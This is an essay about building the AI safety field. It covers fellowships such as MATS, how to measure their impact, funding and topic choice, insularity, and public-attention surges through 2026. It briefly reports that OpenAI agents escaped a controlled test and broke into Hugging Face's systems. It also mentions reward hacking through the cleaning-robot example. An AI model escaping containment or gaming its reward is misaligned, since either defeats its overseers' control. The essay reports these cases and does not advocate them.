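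The jobs that stay empty, including those at METR, mostly require more experience than a new fellow has. Employers say they are short of senior researchers who can supervise others, and of research managers, who help researchers plan and finish projects and need not be brilliant researchers. Perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety. Together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and they pass over promising projects because they have no time to assess them. Organisations also struggle to find heads of operations, because candidates tend to be either committed beginners or experienced managers who know little about the field.

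A field can have too many beginners and too few experienced researchers at the same time. Suppose it has 100 researchers who can each supervise four beginners, so it has room for 400. If the fellowships train 2,000, the other 1,600 will be looking for work while employers complain that good people are hard to find. Employers respond by hiring only beginners who can already work alone, which makes a first job even harder to get.

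More fellowships for beginners will not quickly produce more good supervisors, because becoming one takes years. Some programmes now look for people later in their careers. MATS offers up to 30 residencies a year, which last 6 to 24 months and pay $155,000 to $285,000 a year, and Anthropic has a programme for established technical leaders. Both are too new to have results.

An established outsider is also at a disadvantage in the ordinary competition. For its empirical research track, MATS gave half the weight to research skill and the rest to technical and soft skills. It counted the research score in full if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, but multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. A number theorist with a perfect research score would therefore get the same research credit as a machine learning student who scored 60%. The pivot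 penalty suggests that this discount may fairly predict how the number theorist would do in the first year. But it also makes the best-known programme poorly designed to recruit the kind of person Bostrom had in mind when he repeated the joke about the Fields Medal.

### What "80% work in AI safety" leaves out

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni from before 2025 now work on AI safety. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of the fellows who had stayed on for extra months were working full time on AI safety about five months after the programme, and another 22% were doing some related work. That is a total of 83%, so the 80% figure is probably about right if it includes people who work on safety only some of the time.

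MATS's 2025 alumni survey is harder to use. It covers only the 123 people who chose to reply, and MATS warns in its analysis that they are mostly the engaged and successful ones. The analysis is also inconsistent. Its results by year imply that about 95% of respondents work at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab, which is impossible if each person has one employer and labs do not count as safety organisations. The text below those results gives 50–80% for safety organisations.

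Even an accurate placement rate would not show how much difference MATS made. MATS picks about one applicant in 18, and such able and determined people might well have entered the field without it. In one of its surveys, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, suspects that MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the effect of its training.

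She points out that a fellow's new job enlarges the field only if the fellow would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would have taken the job. Let $p_1$ be the share of fellows who work in the field after the programme, $p_0$ the share who would have done so without it, and $r$ the share of the extra jobs that an equally good person would otherwise have filled. Then

$$\text{people added per fellow} = (p_1 - p_0)(1 - r).$$

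Suppose a programme has 100 fellows and 80% of them get jobs in the field ($p_1 = 0.8$). If 50% would have got such jobs without the programme ($p_0 = 0.5$), and 70% of the additional hires take posts that someone else would have filled ($r = 0.7$), the programme adds nine people to the field. If $p_0$ and $r$ are both 0.2, it adds 48. MATS could advertise an 80% placement rate in either case. The large number of qualified beginners looking for work suggests that $r$ is high for junior research posts. It would be much lower for research managers.

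Thomas-Walters reviewed 17 training programmes, on which donors have spent at least $70 million, and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and has raised $35 million, says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the term or say how many graduates it asked. The small AI Safety Camp, by contrast, paid for an outside assessment and published it in full, including a warning that people who seemed to have made great progress because of the camp might have made it anyway. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that Coefficient Giving has studied MATS in detail without publishing the results.

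Most of the evidence on what would have happened otherwise therefore comes from asking participants. In MATS's alumni survey, which 46% answered, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Someone who saw only a one in five chance that their publication depended on MATS could honestly answer "possibly", so the 78% is consistent with either a large or a small effect. Individual cases are more persuasive. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that it would not exist without MATS. One such organisation might be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements, although Hobbhahn cannot know what he would have founded instead.

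Kidd also objected that MATS mainly tries to get people into the field sooner. In the survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. As in Bostrom's account of discoveries, how much this matters depends on how far away the danger is. A researcher who starts six months sooner gains about 5% more working time if the danger is ten years away, but 20% more if it is three years away. Kidd expects very advanced AI within a few years, so he has reason to value speed. Fellowships may also save employers work screening applicants, even when they add nobody to the field.

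Programmes already score their applicants, so they could run a better test fairly cheaply by comparing people who just got in with people who just missed. The two groups should be similar, because scores are poor at separating people near the cutoff. One senior researcher looked back at his ratings of 60 junior researchers and found that he had first rated the two who turned out best "somewhat above average" and "below average". Eighteen months after the decision, somebody could check LinkedIn to see who worked in the field, without sending a survey.

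The difficulty is that the groups are small. If $n$ people are in each group and a share $q$ of them work in the field, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

With $q = 0.65$ and 120 people in each group, the smallest difference a study could reliably detect is 17 percentage points, which would be good enough to learn something about MATS. With 15 in each group it is 49 points, so small programmes would have to pool their data.

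Kidd doubted the value of a randomised trial because mentors are unpaid volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows. Comparing past applicants avoids this problem. The ML4Good organiser worried that this comparison covers only the weakest participants accepted, when a course exists mainly for its best three. Thomas-Walters answered that the best three are also the most likely to have succeeded anyway. That seems right about getting a job, but the results would still leave out a founder like Hobbhahn.

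### Who chooses the topics?

Programmes and grants also affect what newcomers study, because funders decide which subjects can support a career. Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and it does not fund some broad categories of project. When so few grantmakers handle so much money, their doubts about a subject can leave it without funding. This may have happened to agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning machines. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that donors stopped finding such theory convincing once large language models arrived. But MIRI, where much of this work began, also lost faith in it, and in 2024 turned from technical research to communications and policy.

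Grants and research have not always grown together. In governance, grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and publications followed. In interpretability, the number of papers rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, although *A genealogy of AI safety* records only about $1 million in grants for the subject. That figure excludes what Anthropic and other labs pay their own interpretability researchers, so company budgets may have supported interpretability research as donors' grants supported governance research.

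Mentors pass on their own interests more directly, because a fellow usually learns the field by working on the mentor's project. Kidd calls mentors MATS's main client and says strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. MATS deliberately includes some unusual mentors in each round, but if most mentors work on testing language models, most fellows will learn to do the same and will teach it to others a few years later.

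MATS has changed along with its mentors. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives its full name as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. By 2026 it was called Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, and theory was one of five tracks, alongside empirical research, policy and strategy, technical governance, and computing infrastructure. Many mentors now care more about whether a fellow can run machine learning experiments than about how well the fellow knows the arguments for AI risk. The new name is weak evidence on its own, but McAleese's list of organisations also shows that much of the field now works on existing models. Two of its largest technical teams, at the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, mainly test such models.

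The labs offer the most jobs and have the models researchers most want to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or at one of six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities. The three labs named above each had more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities, so their choice of topics probably influences researchers elsewhere.

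Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for work on risky uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. They found it in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These percentages are probably too low. A paper counted as medical only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "hospital", "clinician" or "health insurance", so the search could miss one about doctors and patients.

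The comparison between companies and universities is more reliable, because the same search terms applied to both. When papers with authors at several institutions were divided among those institutions, universities had 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as companies. They had about six times as many on medicine (53 against 9) and nearly seven times as many on misinformation (53 against 8). They had only slightly more on accuracy (28 against 24), which includes hallucinations, the false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. Companies have a commercial reason to reduce hallucinations, but less reason to publish evidence that their chatbots mislead voters.

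Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure and a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think led researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with Silva and Oduro's data, in which hardly any safety papers were mainly about uncooperative AI or similar dangers. The research contains little about either rogue superintelligence or chatbots that manipulate teenagers.

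### Is the field too closed?

Some critics think that field-building has produced a community that mostly talks to itself. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) studies the habits by which this community decides what it knows. It describes four ways in which the community's ideas develop and spread: online community-building (career advice and web forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. These activities both recruit people and produce the claims that make AI risk seem urgent, so the recruitment and the claims reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that powerful AI is near gives readers a reason to change career, and some of them go on to write more forecasts. A summary of the project by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, adds that members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations,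 which maintains their influence over debates about AI.

Every research field both recruits people and produces knowledge, so this pattern alone does not show that the claims are wrong. The paper also appeared in a journal issue whose editors argue, in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can publish. But the worry is reasonable where entry to the field depends on holding the right opinions. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking. The formula for the empirical track does not include this score, so it may have made little difference. A programme that did select on it would increase agreement within the field even if the reference ranking was wrong.

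People inside the field have made similar complaints. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) recalls a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, from about two years earlier, in which "being too insular" was among the main mistakes they saw in the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world outside universities, these researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A forum post can reach most interested readers within a day, while a journal article may take a year. But commenters are probably more likely than journal reviewers to share the post's assumptions.

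Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* maps co-authorship among AI safety and ethics researchers. They took 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified each by counting its keywords from a safety list and from an ethics list. They drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. In this network, 83.1% of links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. Among pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected by five links or fewer, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

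The divide is probably real, but 83.1% overstates it. Authors get their labels from their papers, so writing a paper together makes two people's labels more alike. Someone with only safety papers can't have written one with someone who has only ethics papers, because the shared paper would have to be both. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this. In the network, 51% of authors were "mixed", with keywords from both lists. The published percentages are exactly consistent with every author being placed on one side or the other, so the calculation probably assigned mixed authors to whichever side they leaned towards.

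Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics. However, the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from a few very productive authors and has little to do with the divide. Roytburg and Miller call the connection extremely fragile because the share of paths through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8% when they removed 200 leading authors. With shuffled labels, it fell slightly further, from 86.4% to 47.5%. Co-authorship is also only one kind of contact, and researchers may read and use work by people they would never write with.

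Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to tying AI safety to existential risk. They warn that researchers who care about safety for other reasons may feel excluded, the public may think the subject is only about extinction, and people who doubt the extinction arguments may resist useful safety measures. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, the unusual cases that can confuse an AI system. Others covered attacks on models, safe learning by trial and error, and ways to monitor what AI systems do.

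Their review shows that a lot of practical safety research was not motivated by fears of superintelligence. But it found such a wide range of work partly because its search picked up papers containing "robust" as well as "safe" or "align". The search also ended in November 2023 and left out the forums where people discuss existential risk most. The review provides no evidence on how many researchers have stayed away because of the field's reputation, which matters most for the supply of people.

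Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition under which AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They note that this conflicts with how many people in the field talk. Under this definition, someone who audits hiring software for racial bias is a safety researcher, and much of the divide between AI ethics and AI safety disappears. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, similarly call the split between ethics and alignment a false binary, with a stereotype on each side. A wider definition might make newcomers feel more welcome, but it would not increase the small number of people who study how humans could lose control of AI, and it could hide how few they are.

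Defenders of a narrow agenda can reply that a young field needs shared problems, because few researchers can build on or check each other's results if everyone works on something different. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, turned a philosophical worry into five questions that people could study with ordinary experiments. One was how to stop a system from earning its reward in a way nobody intended, as a cleaning robot might by disabling its vision so that it detects no mess. Another was how to supervise a system when people have time to check only a little of its work. A researcher could take up either question without having any opinion on superintelligence, and in that sense the narrow agenda helped outsiders enter the field.

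Topics may also follow what researchers can test. Nobody could experiment on a capable language model in 2010, so people wrote philosophy and mathematics. *A genealogy of AI safety* classes 67% of the field's events before 2014 as foundations and strategy, but only 6% of those from 2024 to mid-2026. The first figure is based on only nine events, and the dataset covers recent years more thoroughly, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the direction is clear. It also shows in the number of papers on training models with human feedback, which rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as the method became a standard way to build chatbots.

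Yudkowsky would answer that this is the problem, since the questions researchers can test on today's models may not be the ones that matter for a superintelligent machine. The reply also doesn't explain the gaps that Strauss and colleagues found. Millions of people already use chatbots, so researchers could study now whether these systems mislead patients or change people's political opinions over months of use. The companies hold most of the records needed for such studies and have little reason to share them.

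## What does public attention do to research?

Funders and fellowships enlarge the field gradually, but AI risk has also had three surges of public attention, in 2014–15, 2023 and 2026. New institutions, money or calls for recruits followed each surge, and a new company building advanced AI also followed the first. These developments are hard to credit to warnings alone, because each surge came during rapid progress in AI, which would have attracted researchers and governments anyway.

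### 2014–15: a bestseller and a new lab

Until 2014, people discussed the danger of AI mainly on web forums and at a few institutes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then reached the New York Times bestseller list, and Elon Musk recommended it, calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015, thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The letter described the risks only as pitfalls to avoid, so researchers could sign it without seeming to predict catastrophe.

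Musk then paid for most of the institute's 2015 grants. The grants totalled $7 million, which is small by later standards but came to about $140,000 for each of the 50 or so people in the field. Warnings were probably a larger part of the cause here than in the later surges, since governments were not yet paying for this work and few companies were hiring for it. But the warnings were easier to believe because Google had bought DeepMind in early 2014 and programs that learn from data had recently begun to beat older methods at recognising images.

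The same surge helped produce OpenAI. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Transformer says *Superintelligence* partly motivated the decision.

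According to Transformer, many people in AI safety worked quietly for years because they feared that publicity might start a race to build superintelligence. Founders of other labs were also worried about the risks of AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Former OpenAI staff who worried about safety started Anthropic in 2021, and Musk launched xAI in 2023, the year he signed a letter calling for a pause. Altman wrote in 2023, perhaps teasingly, that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate the arrival of artificial general intelligence, partly by getting many people interested in it.

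This is good evidence that warnings influenced who built advanced AI, but much weaker evidence about how soon anyone built it. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and had ordinary commercial and scientific reasons to do so. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited longer to release a chatbot, but nobody can say whether the delay would have been six months or five years.

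Whether a warning that speeds up AI is still worth giving depends partly on the size of the safety field. Suppose $n$ people work on safety and dangerous AI is $T$ years away. A warning adds $\Delta n$ people and shortens the time by $\Delta T$. Safety researchers get more done before the deadline if

$$(n+\Delta n)(T-\Delta T) > nT.$$

If the deadline is 20 years away and a warning adds 50 people, the warning helps a field of 50 as long as it brings the danger forward by less than ten years, but for a field of 1,100 the limit is about ten months. The formula leaves out that researchers may learn more once they have capable models to study, which would make some of the lost time matter less. Still, it suggests that a warning in 2015 could have justified much more acceleration than the same warning now.

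### 2023: chatbots, two statements and government institutes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. A week later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky then argued in TIME for a complete shutdown, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

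None of the frontier labs paused, but governments responded. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the question of existential risk reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the President's lectern in the European Parliament. In November, Britain held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes, which would test advanced models.

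ChatGPT alone would probably have prompted new policies, perhaps on jobs, copyright and privacy. But governments would probably have had less reason to set up institutes to test models for catastrophic abilities if nobody had warned them about catastrophes. The warnings are therefore probably much of the reason the institutes do this testing, and ChatGPT is probably much of the reason ministers acted so quickly.

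Private donations did not rise with public attention, partly because FTX collapsed in the month ChatGPT appeared. Much of the new money came from governments, which wanted people to test models and write policy. This is consistent with the growth in governance research. The new chatbots may have contributed as much as the warnings did to the later jump in safety papers.

*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) lists five of the critics' objections to the warnings: the risks are speculative, they divert attention from present harms, the companies want to avoid regulation, the warnings hold back AI's benefits, and they add to the hype. Joanna Bryson, for example, accused the statement's backers of trying to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. No evidence from a lab's private discussions has settled what its executives intended, and Hinton,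 who had just left Google, had no obvious commercial reason to join them.

### 2026: a resignation that 170 million views followed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that month, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

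In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 170 million views within about a week, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Coxon appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News, and a reporter from the celebrity site TMZ asked Matt Damon about human extinction.

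Others had said similar things with far less effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with Jan Leike's in 2024, which had 6.1 million views, and one by the departing Anthropic researcher Mrinank Sharma in February 2026, which had about a million. But Coxon had support from people still at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, said he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. A few days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, say such calls from chief executives added to the surge.

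Lichtenberg also points to a public that had already turned against data centres. Polls first showed majority opposition to them in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. People who already distrusted AI companies had more reason to share a warning from an insider.

Another possibility is an information cascade, in which people copy one another instead of using their own judgement. Suppose people start with even odds on whether a warning is right, and each person judges correctly two times in three. If the first two people endorse it, the odds rise to 4 to 1. The third person may privately disagree, but that only lowers the odds to 2 to 1, so it still makes sense to endorse the warning. Everyone after that is in the same position. A million endorsements could then provide no more information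 than the first two, even if the warning is true.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports some critics' claim that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours large companies. In 2023 some critics made nearly the opposite accusation, that companies were using talk of extinction to avoid regulation. Either might be true of particular executives, but it is too easy to attribute opposite motives to such warnings after the event. An employee who resigns also has less to gain from a higher valuation than one who stays. Axios adds that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly worried in private for months.

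### What the polls show

Polls after Coxon's post make it look as though public fear jumped, but few of them repeated an earlier question. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Public First asked 2,064 adults about the risk for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the breakdown:

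| Answer in September 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| The risk is significant | 20% |
| The risk is moderate | 26% |

News reports added these together and said that 63% saw a risk to humanity. That is higher than 53%, but someone who sees a moderate risk may not think destruction is likely. Without the "moderate" group, the share is 37%, which would make fear appear to have fallen. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports an even larger share from another poll, whose question was about a possible threat to survival.

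Reuters/Ipsos repeated a question about AI's effect on society. The share of Americans who thought the effect was negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll of 1,277 people that ended on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August poll was about the same size and both samples were random, sampling error alone could produce a difference of up to about 3.8 points, so opinion may not have changed.

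The surge may have done more to make people think about AI risk than to change their views of it. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Politicians have reason to notice when voters start thinking about a subject, even if their opinions stay the same. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and candidates faced midterm elections in November.

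### Did anyone join the field?

Applications, grants and new posts would be more useful evidence of the effect on researchers, but there is very little of it so far. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 fellowship on 6 September, just before Coxon's post, so that round cannot show the post's effect. Before the surge, MATS had also announced that it would move to three fellowships a year, so the post cannot have caused that expansion. The monthly stipend rose from $5,000 for the autumn fellowship to $6,400 for the winter one, and the increase may attract applicants regardless of the news.

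By early November cleverhack had added three programmes to its list: Anthropic's residency for established technical leaders, the M3 fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, which helps technical people move into policy. M3 and the Longitude programme developed from an existing residency, and the organisers of all three may have planned them before September. No programme seems to have published a before-and-after count of applicants.

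The clearest attempt to turn attention into recruits was an 80,000 Hours podcast episode of 30 November, whose transcript was titled *It's still up to us in 2027*. Luisa Rodriguez asked listeners who already thought superintelligence might be a year or two away to plan a move into AI safety that week and to apply for several jobs before Christmas. She asked even people working to save children's lives or protect animals to leave that work, though she said it was painful to ask.

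Rodriguez had previously hedged when people asked whether they should switch. She now thought labs might soon hand most AI development to their own models, and that people could lose control within 12 to 18 months. She relayed a calculation by Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on scenarios with little time left. If the year ahead is the last in which people can help, and switching takes three months, a recruit has nine useful months. Waiting one month cuts that by about 11%, to eight. With ten years left, the same delay reduces the useful time by less than 1%.

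A short deadline also makes training newcomers less worthwhile. If a supervisor spends two months teaching a recruit who then has seven months to contribute, the benefit may be small, and the field already lacks supervisors. Rodriguez says that many organisations are understaffed and that substantial funding is available for good projects, but she concedes that employers want people who already know the field and can direct their own work. She also says that people fairly often drop out once they see how much effort switching takes.

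The appeal could change what researchers work on more than how many of them there are. Zabel recommends influencing AI companies, working on policies that can move quickly, or doing safety research that produces results soon. Someone who accepts her deadline has no reason to spend five years on a theory of how idealised machines reason. If the deadline is wrong, the field will have given up slow work that it could have finished. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving funds both 80,000 Hours and some of the groups she recommends, though she may still believe the deadline.

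### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of this attention argue that the public and politicians can worry about only so much. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in AI, said in 2023 that treating existing harms as less important than hypothetical ones shifts money and legislative attention away from the existing harms. According to Transformer, people in AI safety had the opposite worry, that campaigning on jobs or surveillance would push existential risk out of legislation.

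*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the first worry in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, each with a short opening text. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

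The catastrophe headlines made participants more likely to think AI capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument predicts that ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, should have fallen. Compared with the control group, they changed as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
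|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI can cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| They are likely | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| They are likely | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact would be large | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact would be large | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

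A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values because testing many hypotheses is likely to produce a few low P values by chance. Only one of the seven results clearly differs from zero, and it is an increase. The one decrease had a P value just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it did not recur in the third experiment.

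Reading about extinction did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophes, whatever they had read. But they could rate every harm as worrying, whereas a minister who can introduce one AI bill, or an editor with room for one story, has to choose. The control group read nothing, so some of the increases may come from reading about AI at all rather than about catastrophe. The experiments also tested a few headlines on one occasion, whereas critics worry about years of coverage.

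An analyst who works on AI governance and leans towards the safety side looked for effects outside the laboratory in late 2023. The evidence fell into five groups:

- **Policy:** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. But at the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.
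- **Searches:** More interest in existential risk went with less interest in copyright and slightly less in "AI ethics", but more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and in the linguist Emily Bender. For ten of 14 topics, the relationship could have been zero.
- **Followers:** AI ethics advocates gained followers on Twitter at least as fast during and after the surge as before it.
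- **Funding:** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five. Its annual support rose almost fourfold. In November, ten philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.
- **Environmentalism:** Climate change gets more attention than air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Rich countries have nevertheless reduced air pollution, while exposure in poor countries has stayed high.

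None of this is strong evidence. The search analysis assumes that general interest in AI is the only important influence on searches for both existential risk and the other topics. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so they may have decided on the August 2023 grants before the surge. The analyst eventually concluded that the argument about distraction matters less than the underlying disagreement about how large each risk is.

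Newer evidence suggests that different worries about AI often grow together. In an Associated Press poll from September 2026, about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. If Lichtenberg is right about data centres, anger over electricity prices helped draw attention to the risk of extinction.

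### Attention can grow while influence moves

Silva and Oduro focus instead on who decides what safety means. They say that the AI safety field has used political and financial influence to move policy towards existential risks and away from harms that people already suffer. Rising public concern about bias would not refute this, because the public does not make policy.

Silva and Oduro's best example is the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish. These list the model abilities that would make a company add safeguards or stop work, and they concentrate on biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no equivalent threshold for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing or employment. The two exceptions Silva and Oduro name are Nvidia's framework, which covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory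 results in ordinary use. In Silva and Oduro's data, 78% of ethics papers mention direct harms to society, but only 11% of safety papers do.

An invented example shows how both sides could be right. In 2020, officials spend 100 hours in meetings about present harms from AI and 10 about catastrophe. By 2026, they spend 150 and 300. The time spent on present harms has risen by half, but its share has fallen from 91% to 33%. If the officials use this time to agree on one definition of safety or one set of tests, people concerned with catastrophe will have more say. Research at the leading conferences has followed a milder version of this pattern. Safety and ethics papers both grew in number, but safety papers overtook ethics papers.

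Policy has shifted away from bias in some places, but talk of extinction is only one possible cause. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. The same year, the Trump administration, which opposed much federal work on diversity, removed "safety" from the name of the American institute. Concern about bias and concern about extinction both lost influence in Washington that year, so neither can simply have displaced the other. In the European Union, the AI Act sets strict rules for systems used in hiring and credit, where discrimination is a main concern.

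*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Testing that would require records of choices people had to make, such as grant committees' decisions, summit agendas and legislators' diaries. A researcher could compare how often officials met each group before and after May 2023, in countries where the extinction statement got a lot of coverage and countries where it got little.

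Sætra and Danaher think institutions can handle both immediate and long-term risks. A chemical company prepares for a spill next week and for the long-term decline of its business, without treating one as a distraction from the other. They class extinction as an unlikely but enormous risk and bias as an almost certain but smaller one, so that regulators can respond to each in proportion. They acknowledge that some critics would reject this approach because they see the choice of which risks to measure as political.

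### How long surges last

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", using America's concern about the environment as his example. First, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. Then some event alarms people, who assume that society can solve the problem quickly. Next they realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines until the problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before the cycle began. Agencies and programmes founded during the alarm tend to survive.

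The years after 2023 fit this fairly well. Search interest in existential risk from AI had dropped back by the end of that year. In 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) concluded that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. It tested messages on 1,063 people and recommended talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. As late as March 2026, a San Francisco protest against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer.

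Public concern stayed above its 2022 level, though. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. The British institute also kept its staff and budget under its new name and became one of the largest employers in the field.

Signs of Downs's third stage had appeared by autumn 2026. The House of Representatives began a seven-week recess soon after Coxon's post, and Understanding AI called legislation unlikely before the new year. Campaigners wanted a global treaty to pause frontier AI, while industry supporters had built a political fund that reported raising more than $75 million. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* for 10 November covered midterm gains for candidates who backed AI regulation and a clash among safety advocates over strategy.

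Downs thought interest in a problem fades partly because the problem stops being exciting. AI differs from his typical issue in this respect, because AI companies keep producing new incidents and models. But he also thought interest fades when the arrangements that cause a problem benefit many people. In the October 2025 YouGov survey, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, and a pause could deny them better ones.

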